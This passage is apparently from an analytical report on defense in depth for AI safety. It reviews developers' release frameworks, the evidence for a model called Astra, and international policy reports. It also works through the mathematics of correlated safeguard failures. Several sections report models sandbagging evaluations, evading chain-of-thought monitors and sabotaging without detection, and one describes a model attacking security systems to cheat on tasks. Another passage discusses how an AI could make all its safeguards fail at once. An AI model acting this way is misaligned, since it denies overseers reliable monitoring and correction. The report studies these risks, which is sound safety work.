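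None of this specifies how sure the company has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, found its structure more sensible than before but objected that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so OpenAI had committed itself to little. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi thought the framework assumed that ordinary defense in depth would be enough for models in the High category, and probably even for those in the Critical category above it, and he disagreed. OpenAI's text was stricter about Critical models, saying it would halt their development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But when Astra reached that category, the company strengthened the familiar kinds of safeguard and released it. The blogger had read OpenAI's intentions correctly, though that doesn't settle whether the safeguards are sufficient.

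Google DeepMind requires the remaining risk to be at an "acceptable level". When a model reaches one of the company's critical thresholds, the company must also write a safety case, an argument that others can assess, showing how it has reduced the risk. It considers how well the safeguards stand up to testing, how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other models are available to the public.

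The last of these can make a release acceptable without any improvement in the safeguards. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weak protection, Google's release adds less to the danger. OpenAI's framework makes a similar allowance if the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, the company publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. Such comparisons may be sensible policy, but a reader who knows only that a company found its layers adequate can't tell how much that judgment depended on the layers themselves.

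Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new version of the framework as an improvement but finds that it still depends on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* turned the inference into a rule. Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a danger threshold once it had put the required safeguards in place and confirmed that the model didn't need stronger ones. This rule is clearer than a general judgment about risk, because one can check whether a company has installed a promised safeguard. But somebody must first make the difficult decision about which safeguards to require. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy in February, partly to make its decisions more transparent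 and accountable.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI's figures for Astra's protection against misuse mainly measure refusals. On the company's own collection of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still didn't refuse about one in twelve, which is why OpenAI wants filters behind it. The announcement doesn't give the share of those requests that the filters stopped, and the case for combining refusals with filters depends more on that share than on the refusal rate.

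OpenAI did try to break the safeguards in other ways. It repeated jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check they no longer worked, and it attacked the new model with automated red teaming. Such attacks can reveal a path through several layers at once, provided the testers run them against the complete system, but they can't rule out other paths.

The most striking result on unauthorized behavior by the model itself comes from a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and made it possible to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none. The testers didn't let the usual safeguards interfere. This is the right way to find out whether the model has improved, but it means the result covers only one layer. A week after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its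 detailed report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Astra's behavior improved, but it became harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. In most of these tests, OpenAI had instructed the model to hide, so the results show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. Even so, the new model has fewer holes in the first slice, its behavior, and more in the second, monitoring.

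This complicates another piece of OpenAI's evidence. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the flagging system may have missed more, particularly if it relied on the chain of thought. The cheating test favors the first explanation, because there the testers could see whether the model went after the forbidden targets. But a company that uses one layer to measure another has to consider whether the layer doing the measuring has changed.

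### Interpretability as one more layer

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of neural networks, has used the layered picture to lower expectations of his own field. In a 2025 personal essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argued that researchers should not expect to be able to look inside an advanced model and establish with high confidence that it isn't deceiving them. Current methods give an incomplete and partly inaccurate account of what a network computes, and failure to find deception is far from proof that there is none.

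Nanda still thought interpretability was worthwhile, because tests of behavior also have a serious weakness. A deceptive model that recognizes a test can behave well until it is over. Looking at the model's internal activity might catch some of what those tests miss. He therefore recommended interpretability as one part of a portfolio of defenses, but doubted that the whole portfolio would make a superintelligent system highly reliable.

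Nanda and the developers agree that no single method is enough, but he draws a much weaker conclusion from it. An extra imperfect layer can be worth paying for even if the combination remains inadequate. Research on a layer is justified if the layer catches something the others miss, but deciding to release a model requires some idea of what all the layers miss. Astra gives his recommendation some support. After finding that the model could sometimes evade monitors that read its chain of thought, OpenAI concluded that it needed ways of checking alignment that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

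### How much thought lies behind the phrase?

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, complained in an interview that "there has not been much systematic thinking" about what defense in depth means for AI. He was discussing a 2025 paper in which he and Florian Mai compared alignment techniques by the conditions under which each would fail. He was worried that two academics, one from philosophy and one from machine learning, had to do such basic work. He would have expected AI companies, and the policymakers who regulate them, to think about risk this way already.

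The developers can fairly reply, at least in part, that they have thought about what happens after a layer fails. OpenAI's claim about monitoring starts from a case where the model hasn't refused. A technical paper from Google DeepMind (Shah and colleagues, 2025), which the company's framework refers to, proposes two lines of defense against a misaligned model. Training is supposed to align the model, and measures such as monitoring and access control are supposed to limit the harm if it doesn't. Planning the second line on the assumption that the first has failed is much of what a nuclear engineer would recommend.

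They could also say that a company doesn't need a theory of how layers fail together if it attacks the complete system and sees what gets through. This is a good argument, and such testing may be the most practical approach for a chatbot's filters. It works less well when a model can tell it is being tested, or when even one accident would be unacceptable.

OpenAI has since conceded part of Dung's point. It published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra to the public. The paper argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, as in other dangerous industries. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star"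 and acknowledged that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

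## What work does the picture do in policy documents?

Policy documents mostly use the layered picture to advise against depending on any one safeguard. Policy writers rarely have to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release, so they can recommend layers without saying how well the layers must work together. A series of international reports shows this clearly, because it reworks the same short passage in successive editions.

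### One passage, four editions

The series began after a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Independent experts write the reports with support from the British government. The EU, the UN and about 30 countries nominate advisers.

The interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) used the Swiss cheese metaphor as a heading. Under it, the report said that AI that has many uses, changes quickly and is hard to understand may need oversight from several kinds of expert and from the communities it affects. It may also need "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", so that if one fails, others still work. Elsewhere, the report argued for layers because no existing method can guarantee safety, even partly.

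The first full edition, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, has almost the same sentence about layers, but it puts "defence in depth" first and mentions the Swiss cheese model only as another name for it. An example from medicine replaces the advice about whom to involve: vaccines, masks and hand-washing can together cut the risk of infection substantially, although none of them works perfectly. Bengio also extended the layers beyond the AI model to the equipment and chemicals an attacker would need. He warned that such methods are unlikely to be enough on their own, because they deal with accidents, malfunctions and malicious use rather than more complex systemic risks, such as upheaval in the labor market.

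The International AI Safety Report team added two shorter updates in autumn 2025 because the field was moving too quickly for one report a year, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first update covered capabilities and risks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and included a Swiss cheese diagram with four slices: measures taken during training, measures taken when a company builds the model into a product, monitoring after release, and societal resilience, which means society's ability to resist harm, recover from it and adapt.

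Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the drawing and the infection example in the second full edition and gave societal resilience its own section.

| Edition | Use of the cheese | If one layer fails | Independence, in the passage on layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | Heading | Others "will still be effective" | "Independent and overlapping" layers |
| Bengio, January 2025 | Another name for defense in depth | Others "will still be effective" | "Independent and overlapping" layers |
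| Bengio and colleagues, November 2025 | Diagram | Others "may still succeed" | Not mentioned |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Diagram | Others "can still prevent harm" | "Independent safeguards" |

Some of these changes are probably just drafting changes, since a table in the 2026 edition repeats the 2025 definition, including the words "will still be effective". But "may" is accurate, because whether the second layer works depends on why the first one failed. The passages that call for independent layers don't explain how to tell whether layers are independent, even for the 2026 edition's own example of a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and other monitors.

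The captions under the two diagrams also differ slightly. The November 2025 caption says that current techniques for managing AI risk "are all flawed", while the one from three months later says they "have flaws". Both claim that layering can offer "much stronger protection", but neither gives a figure for how much stronger.

The warning about systemic risks also became milder. The 2025 edition described defense in depth as generally not sufficient for them, while the 2026 edition states that it "may play less of a role". Yet the 2026 section on resilience describes resilience as defense in depth, and its examples include unemployment insurance and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Unemployment insurance limits the damage afterwards, more like the emergency response outside a nuclear plant than like Reason's slices, which stand between a hazard and its victims.

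### Vaccines, masks and hand-washing

The infection example is easy to follow because most readers have lived through a pandemic, and part of it applies well to AI. In both cases, the precautions are imperfect, act at different points, and are the responsibility of different people. A mask is worth wearing even if it stops only some of the virus, and a filter that misses some dangerous requests can be worth having for the same reason.

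The precautions also work in physically different ways. Soap removes a virus from the skin, a mask catches droplets, and a vaccine prepares the immune system. A new variant that escapes the antibodies is no better at getting through cloth. AI safeguards may have much more in common, particularly if a developer makes the chatbot and its filters from the same base model. The medical precautions aren't fully independent either, because people have to use them. Distrust of health officials is a latent condition that may lead someone to refuse both the vaccine and the mask.

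The comparison is weakest when someone is trying to get past the defenses. Unlike a virus, which evolves but doesn't plan, a person whom a chatbot has refused can work out what went wrong and ask again in another way. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that defenders of AI systems face opponents who actively look for weak points, whereas the threat is more static in many other fields with layered defenses. According to the November 2025 update, skilled attackers with ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. A safeguard that stops most single attempts may therefore do little against someone who keeps trying.

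Sometimes the hazard that safeguards are meant to stop is the model itself, and Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Vaccine researchers don't have this problem, because a virus behaves the same way inside a clinical trial as outside it.

Public health officials also measure success differently. They want fewer infections across a whole population, and each infection they prevent may prevent others, so a large average reduction is a success even if many people still fall ill. A large average reduction in common AI harms, such as scams or wrong medical advice, is a success too. But if one person with the recipe for a nerve agent could kill thousands, the average matters less than whether anyone gets the recipe. The example therefore suits malfunctions and everyday misuse better than the rare catastrophes that developers' safety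 frameworks mostly address.

### When several slices disappear at once

The 2026 edition discusses companies that publish their models' weights, a case the infection example leaves out. As with a stolen model, anyone who downloads such an "open-weight" model can strip out its safeguards or run it without them, and the developer can't easily monitor its use or recall the copies. A single decision to release the weights therefore removes much of the protection in the first three slices of the diagram.

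The remaining protections are mainly the developer's exclusion of material from the training data and the protections in society. Bengio and colleagues cited research in which removing harmful material from the training data was ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defenses added later, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

The societal layer can work whichever model an attacker has used. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, health agencies can watch for early signs of an outbreak, and governments can stockpile medicines. A person who has talked a chatbot into helping still has to get the order past the DNA company. These measures are much more like the mask and the vaccine than two filters on the same chatbot are, because they work in different ways and different organizations run them. Extending the row of slices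 beyond the model is therefore probably the most useful thing the series has done with the picture. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence about how well most of these measures work against harms involving AI.

### Breadth as well as depth

Ee and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked for a better model than medicine. They found approaches similar to defense in depth in several dangerous industries: the Swiss cheese model in aviation, an analysis of successive protective layers in chemical plants, a "web of prevention" in biosecurity, and a design philosophy for nuclear weapons called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. In all these fields, failure can have severe consequences, the systems are complex, and nobody can predict everything that might go wrong.

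Their opening example is an accident near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961. An American B-52 bomber broke up in flight and released two nuclear bombs. One of them, which had four safety mechanisms, began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one mechanism, the breakup of the aircraft made two more useless, and only the last, a low-voltage switch, prevented a nuclear explosion. Ee and colleagues took this as a warning against relying on a single layer or even a handful. It is at least as good a warning about common causes, since a single accident disabled three of the four layers.

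They recommended both breadth, which means covering many parts of a system and many risks, and depth, which means covering each of them in more than one way. The Swiss cheese picture shows only depth. A policy document that names ten measures against ten different dangers has breadth but no depth, although the list may look like ten layers of defense.

Ee and colleagues took the principles of independence, diversity and redundancy from nuclear power. They illustrated common-cause failure with the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi, which knocked out the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries together. They thought the plant's owner should have waterproofed some of this equipment or moved it to higher ground. But they doubted that AI developers could copy nuclear practice directly. Reactors come in a few well-understood designs and can usually shut down into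 a safe state. AI systems are software, their designs change every few years, and it is harder to estimate how often their safety mechanisms will fail.

Ee and colleagues preferred cybersecurity as a guide because, like AI, it involves changing systems and determined attackers. They proposed looking at an AI developer's defenses from three angles: the jobs that need doing, such as governance and monitoring; the protection each stage of development needs; and the methods attackers use. Each angle reveals gaps that the others may miss. For example, a company that prepares only for known attacks may have no defense against an unknown one, whereas good monitoring could help with both.

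They tried the first two angles on the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. The commitments looked promising but left significant gaps in risk governance, in reviews that would tie a release to the results of a risk assessment, and in monitoring and responding to incidents afterwards. This is a better use of a list than counting its entries, because the aim is to find what is missing.

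### Advice and binding duties

The International AI Safety Report is not binding. *Second key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes it as a synthesis of evidence that makes no specific policy recommendations. Companies do not have to follow its call for independent layers or show that they have done so.

Ee and colleagues gave more specific advice. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, or the Frontier Model Forum to agree on the most important categories in the agency's AI risk management framework. Developers would then adopt "multiple independent measures" for each category. This would rule out a common evasion, in which a company has several safeguards against one danger but only a single weak one against another.

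Actual legal duties concern other things, at least as Bengio and colleagues summarized them in early 2026:

- The EU's AI Act, which is binding, has requirements on transparency, copyright and safety for general-purpose models.
- The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. For the most advanced models it covers evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, information security and reports of serious incidents. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025.
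- California's SB 53, also binding, requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents.
- The Singapore Consensus, by scientists from several countries, is a set of research priorities and imposes no duties.

The summary includes no requirement to show that safeguards fail independently, though a regulator might still raise the matter under a general duty to assess risks. The closest thing to the layered picture is the idea, which Bengio and colleagues credited to the Singapore Consensus, that different organizations can contribute complementary practices over the life of an AI system. But practices described as complementary may not cover one another's gaps.

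The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has funded the outermost slice by awarding grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects to protect societal systems.

Nuclear regulation shows what a stricter duty would look like. In the interim edition, Bengio noted that some regulators require reactor operators to calculate the risk of certain events and keep it below a fixed limit, such as a one-in-a-million chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant. Operators can use layers to meet the limit, but if those layers share a weakness, the calculated risk should be higher. Frontier AI safety frameworks usually have no such numerical limit. Setting one now might not help much, since nobody yet knows how to calculate the risk reliably, but without one, a company can say it has followed the advice as soon as it has several layers.

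### Why the picture suits policymakers

The picture appeals partly because it gives every organization a role. Cloud providers, model developers, the websites that host models and public agencies can each be responsible for a slice. This division is reasonable, since no single organization controls everything from chatbot training to the sale of laboratory chemicals, but each may rely too much on the others' safeguards. Bengio and colleagues observed that individual organizations tend to invest too little in resilience because its benefits are so widely spread. They also found that the organizations involved share too little information to know which risks are the most serious.

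The picture also lets experts agree on a course of action even when they disagree about how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will prove adequate, as the contributors to the 2026 edition did. An optimist and a pessimist can both accept that every safeguard has holes and that several are better than one. This shared ground is useful for a report that needs the cooperation of dozens of governments.

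Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". The picture can also make adding another layer look like a safe compromise, since nobody expects the layer to be perfect. But a layer that does almost nothing is the kind of measure that early action may entrench, and the picture gives no reason to remove it.

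A list of measures can then pass for an assessment of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." The 2026 safety report lists defense in depth between continuous monitoring and ecosystem monitoring in an alphabetical table of nine ways to reduce risk. Defense in depth doesn't belong there, because it is a principle for combining the others. A ministry that worked down the table could tick it off without combining anything. Ee and colleagues called this "checklist compliance" and thought companies could avoid it by working toward outcomes, such as showing that a system is reliable, rather than completing activities.

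Bengio and colleagues avoided this mistake. They gave a weakness for each technical safeguard they listed, and they wrote that policymakers have little information about how well different measures work. They also acknowledged that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. Other publications are less likely to repeat these cautions than the diagram. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduced the diagram for security professionals, though it warned that they lack dependable benchmarks.

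The picture calls for several layers of defense, but some practitioners have only one. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes people who strengthen a single model with better prompts or more training and believe they have built defense in depth. It compares the result to a donut, which still has a hole in the middle however many sprinkles one adds. By contrast, *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, has seven layers and cites Reason. It calculates the chance of a successful attack by multiplying the layers' failure rates, which is correct only if the layers fail independently.

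A real assessment would consider more than the number of layers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, names four things that determine how well a set of barriers works: whether the barriers cover the ways a system can fail, how independently of each other they fail, whether anyone can detect a hidden fault, and whether they act fast enough. The third slice of the November 2025 diagram includes watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated images or text. Watermarks are irrelevant to most routes to a nerve agent, so their coverage is poor. They may be too slow even against a faked video, because millions of people could watch it before anyone checks for the mark.

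## When do several weak layers add up to strong protection?

Several weak layers add up to strong protection if each one stops a good share of the cases that got past the others. A layer's own miss rate, the share of harmful cases it lets through, isn't enough to tell whether it does this. Multiplying the layers' miss rates, as the CivicShield design does, is valid only if the layers meet demanding conditions. Software engineers worked out most of these conditions in the 1980s, while debating whether programmers who work separately make the same mistakes.

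### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose an input filter misses 10 percent of harmful requests, and an output filter behind it also misses 10 percent. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 get past the input filter. If these are no harder for the output filter to catch than other harmful requests, it misses 10 of them, and the two filters together miss 1 percent. If they are the same 100 requests that the output filter misses, it adds no protection. If the two filters miss entirely different requests, the output filter catches all 100. Together, two filters that each miss 10 percent can therefore miss anywhere from zero to 10 percent, depending on how much their misses overlap.

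To find the joint miss rate, one needs the second filter's conditional miss rate, which is its miss rate on only those cases that the earlier layers have already missed. For three layers, A, B and C, the general rule is:

joint miss rate = (A's miss rate) × (B's miss rate on what A missed) × (C's miss rate on what A and B both missed)

This rule holds for any layers. Layers are independent if the failure of some of them doesn't change the odds that another will fail. In that case, each conditional miss rate equals the layer's ordinary miss rate, so one can multiply the ordinary rates.

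Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, showed how much the protection from several layers depends on whether they fail independently. They compared a single safety technique that has a 0.01 probability of failure with a stack of ten techniques that each have a 0.1 probability. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, the chance is still 0.1, which is ten times worse than the single technique. The number of layers and their individual failure rates are therefore not enough to distinguish a nearly perfect defense from a poor one.

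Dung and Mai concluded that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. For example, suppose a company has a filter that misses 10 percent of harmful requests and can add one more. The first candidate misses only 5 percent of all harmful requests, but 45 percent of those the existing filter misses. The second misses 30 percent of all harmful requests, and also 30 percent of those the existing filter misses. The first candidate is better on its own, but 4.5 percent of harmful requests would get past both it and the existing filter, compared with 3 percent for the second.

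### Hard cases are hard for everyone

Having separate teams build the layers isn't enough to make them independent, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from the same specification and the computer uses the answer that a majority of the programs give. The hope was that separate teams would make different mistakes.

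Their argument applies to filters too. Imagine all the filters that competent teams might build for a given task. Call the share of them that would miss a particular input the difficulty of that input. Now pick two of these filters at random, with no contact between the teams. If an input has a difficulty of 0.3, the chance that both filters miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. On any single input, then, the two really are independent. But to get the joint miss rate one has to average the squared difficulty over all inputs, and the average of a set of squares is at least as large as the square of the average:

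joint miss rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the result one gets by assuming independence. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which almost never happens. The variance term is needed because a miss by the first filter is evidence that the input is hard, so the second filter is more likely to miss it too.

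An invented case shows the size of the effect. Suppose that 90 percent of harmful requests are easy, and a typical filter misses 2 percent of them. The other 10 percent are hard, perhaps because they are in a language for which few teams had examples, and a typical filter misses 82 percent of those. Each filter misses 10 percent overall, since 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.1. Two independent filters would miss 1 percent. These two miss

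0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.0676,

or 6.76 percent. In terms of the formula, the squared average contributes 1 percentage point and the variance 5.76.

The second filter does badly because most of the requests that reach it are hard. Hard requests make up only a tenth of the original requests, but 82 percent of those that get past the first filter. The second filter's conditional miss rate is therefore about 68 percent, although it misses only 10 percent of requests in general. A third filter brings the joint miss rate down to about 5.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for three independent filters. The company would need 24 filters of this kind to reach 0.1 percent.

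The formula gives an average over all the pairs of filters that teams might have built, so a particular pair could do better or worse. It also requires the difficulty of each input, which nobody can measure without building many versions of the same filter. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, therefore treats the result mainly as a warning. If two programs each fail once in a thousand times, an engineer can't assume that both will fail only once in a million, and has to measure how often they fail together. Even that isn't possible for the lowest failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) points out that no feasible experiment could confirm that the failures are independent.

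Eckhardt and Lee also assumed, optimistically, that the teams had nothing in common except the task. Filters that share training data or a base model may well have more in common than that.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of the independence assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In the experiment, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then all 27 ran on the same million random tests. A program failed a test if any of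 its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed less than 1 percent of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed together. Shared teaching doesn't explain these joint failures, because programmers at both universities made the same mistakes.

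Four programmers made the mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in pure mathematics, but it sometimes gives the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements of three points when checking whether they lay on a straight line. About half of the faults affected two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee had assumed. They also suggested that testing may remove unusual mistakes more readily than common ones, so the mistakes that survive are more likely to be shared. If that is true of AI safeguards, testing each layer thoroughly will lower every layer's miss rate, but the remaining failures may coincide more often than before.

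The experiment used only one task, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson said they didn't know whether the result would extend to other programs. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. The experiment is strong evidence that separate work doesn't guarantee independent failures, but we can't use the factor of ten between 1,255 and 126 to predict how a pair of chatbot filters would behave.

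Redundancy still helped on average. When Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes and let the majority decide, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. Littlewood and colleagues noted that some trios were still worse than some single programs, so someone relying on one particular trio can't count on the average improvement. They also described a 1985 experiment in which a backup program handled about 70 percent of the main program's failures, so its conditional miss rate was about 30 percent. That rate is much higher than it would be if two good programs failed independently, but the backup was still a large improvement over having none.

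### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI coding agents have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and in 2026 two groups returned to the question of whether such versions fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 preliminary tests and were then run on a million more. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

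Majority voting helped here too. A single program failed on 387 of the million tests on average, and a trio on 131. More than two-thirds of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues are right to call the method useful. But if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on less than one test in a million, so multiplying the failure rates would have underestimated its failures by a factor of several hundred.

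They traced many of the shared failures to especially difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, by contrast, thought that none of their students' common faults came from the specification. For a chatbot's safeguards, the specification is the developer's policy on what counts as harmful. If that policy is vague about, say, questions on pesticide chemistry, every team that builds a filter from it may leave the same gap. The policy would then be a common cause of failure, and hiring another team wouldn't remove it.

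*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares how much majority voting improved reliability with how much it would have if the programs had failed independently. The study used 224 programming problems and twelve models. With five programs, voting raised the average share of problems solved without any error from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement expected under independence. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the improvement expected under independence.

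Changing the programming language or the wording of the prompt mattered much less than changing the model. Two programs can look quite different and still contain the same error. Both studies concern programs that vote, whereas in a row of safeguards a single layer can usually stop a request by itself. Their numbers therefore don't carry over to AI safeguards, whose shared weaknesses need separate evidence. In both arrangements, though, shared failures reduce the value of adding another program or layer.

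### Layers that fail on different cases

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same pool, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the builders deliberately use different methods. An input may then be hard for one method and easy for the other, and the formula becomes:

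joint miss rate = (A's average) × (B's average) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. If they tend to be easy for method B instead, the covariance is negative, and the two layers together do better than independent layers would.

The two filters in the earlier example would protect better together if a different tenth of requests were hard for each. Each filter would still miss 82 percent of its hard requests and 2 percent of the rest, or 10 percent overall. Together they would miss only 0.36 percent, compared with 1 percent for independent filters and 6.76 percent for two filters with the same hard tenth.

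Some AI safeguards plausibly differ in this way, such as a chatbot's text filter and a DNA company's check on its customers' orders, but two text filters from different suppliers might not.

Showing that negative covariance is possible is much easier than showing that a given pair of layers has it. According to Littlewood and colleagues, nobody could justify assuming it in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative correlation in another experiment, but that experiment was rather contrived.

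Choosing a very different method for a second layer can also reduce safety if that method is far less reliable than the first. It may fail so often, even on inputs the first handles poorly, that using the first method for both layers would be safer. If the methods are equally good on average, however, and any one layer can stop the hazard, Littlewood and Miller's mathematics favors spreading the layers evenly across the methods. With three methods and five layers, for example, using them two, two and one times is better than using them three, one and one times. A developer can rarely be sure, though, that its methods are equally good.

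### An opponent who looks for holes

All of these formulas average over the inputs that happen to arrive. Averaging makes sense for radar echoes and for ordinary users who stumble on a harmful answer, but much less when someone is searching for the inputs that the layers handle worst.

In the example where the same tenth of requests is hard for every filter, suppose an attacker learns what kind of request is hard and sends only that kind. Each filter then misses 82 percent of what it receives. Two filters together miss about 67 percent, and even ten together miss about 14 percent. The filters are the same as before, but a layer's miss rate also depends on the mix of cases it receives, which the attacker has changed.

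| Number of filters | Joint miss rate if they are independent | With a hard tenth, ordinary mix of requests | With a hard tenth, only hard requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.76% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.4% | 14% |

An attacker can also try more than once. If ten filters together miss 14 percent of hard requests, and the outcome of each request is independent of the others, someone who sends ten hard requests will get at least one through about 77 percent of the time.

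Layers with different weaknesses hold up much better, so diversity helps even more against an attacker than against chance failures. When the two filters have different hard tenths, an attacker who concentrates on the first filter's weakness must still get past a second filter that misses only 2 percent. The chance of getting past both is 0.82 × 0.02, or less than 2 percent, compared with 67 percent when they share the same hard tenth.

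But this depends on there being no overlap at all. Suppose one request in a thousand is hard for both filters. On an ordinary mix of requests, the joint miss rate rises only from 0.36 to 0.42 percent, a difference few tests would detect. Yet an attacker who finds the overlap will again succeed 67 percent of the time. Against a determined attacker, the average joint miss rate matters less than whether some kind of input gets past every layer, and how hard it is to find.

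Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argued in *Redundancy and diversity in security* that reasoning with probabilities is still valid in security and that some lessons from reliability apply there. They partly disagreed with security experts who had concluded that repeating the same defense is useless against a systematic attack and that even diversity is of doubtful value. Their argument seems right, because a defender doesn't know which attackers will come, what they know or how long they will keep trying, and can express that uncertainty as probabilities. But the defender can't take those probabilities from the behavior of ordinary users.

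The opponent may also be the AI system itself. A model that understood its safeguards and was trying to evade them could choose a course of action that all of them would miss. Accidents are unlikely in Reason's picture because they require failures in every layer to coincide, but such a model could make them coincide deliberately. How much this weakens layered protection depends on the model's abilities. A model that is only somewhat better than its monitors at finding such a course of action will often make mistakes that one of them catches, but more capable models will make fewer of these mistakes.

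### When another layer is a poor investment

People who discuss AI safety on online forums have given other reasons to be cautious about layering. One is that resources are limited, so the choice is often between one strong layer and several weaker ones. Another is that a strong enough attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For instance, using several consumer antivirus programs and firewalls won't keep out a government's hackers if they know about flaws that nobody else has discovered or repaired.

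One strong filter can protect better than several weak ones when the weak ones tend to miss the same attacks. Three weak filters that each miss 20 percent of attacks would together miss 0.8 percent if their misses were independent, slightly fewer than a strong filter that misses 1 percent. But if the second misses 60 percent of the attacks that get past the first, and the third misses 80 percent of those that get past both, together they miss 9.6 percent, almost ten times as many as the strong filter.

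Another reason is complexity. Every layer interacts with the others and may give an attacker something new to exploit. It also makes the system harder to understand, as Reason warned in 1990, which makes errors in the argument for its safety more likely. Layers also inconvenience ordinary users. Ten filters that each wrongly block 1 percent of harmless requests could together block almost 10 percent of them if they rarely block the same ones.

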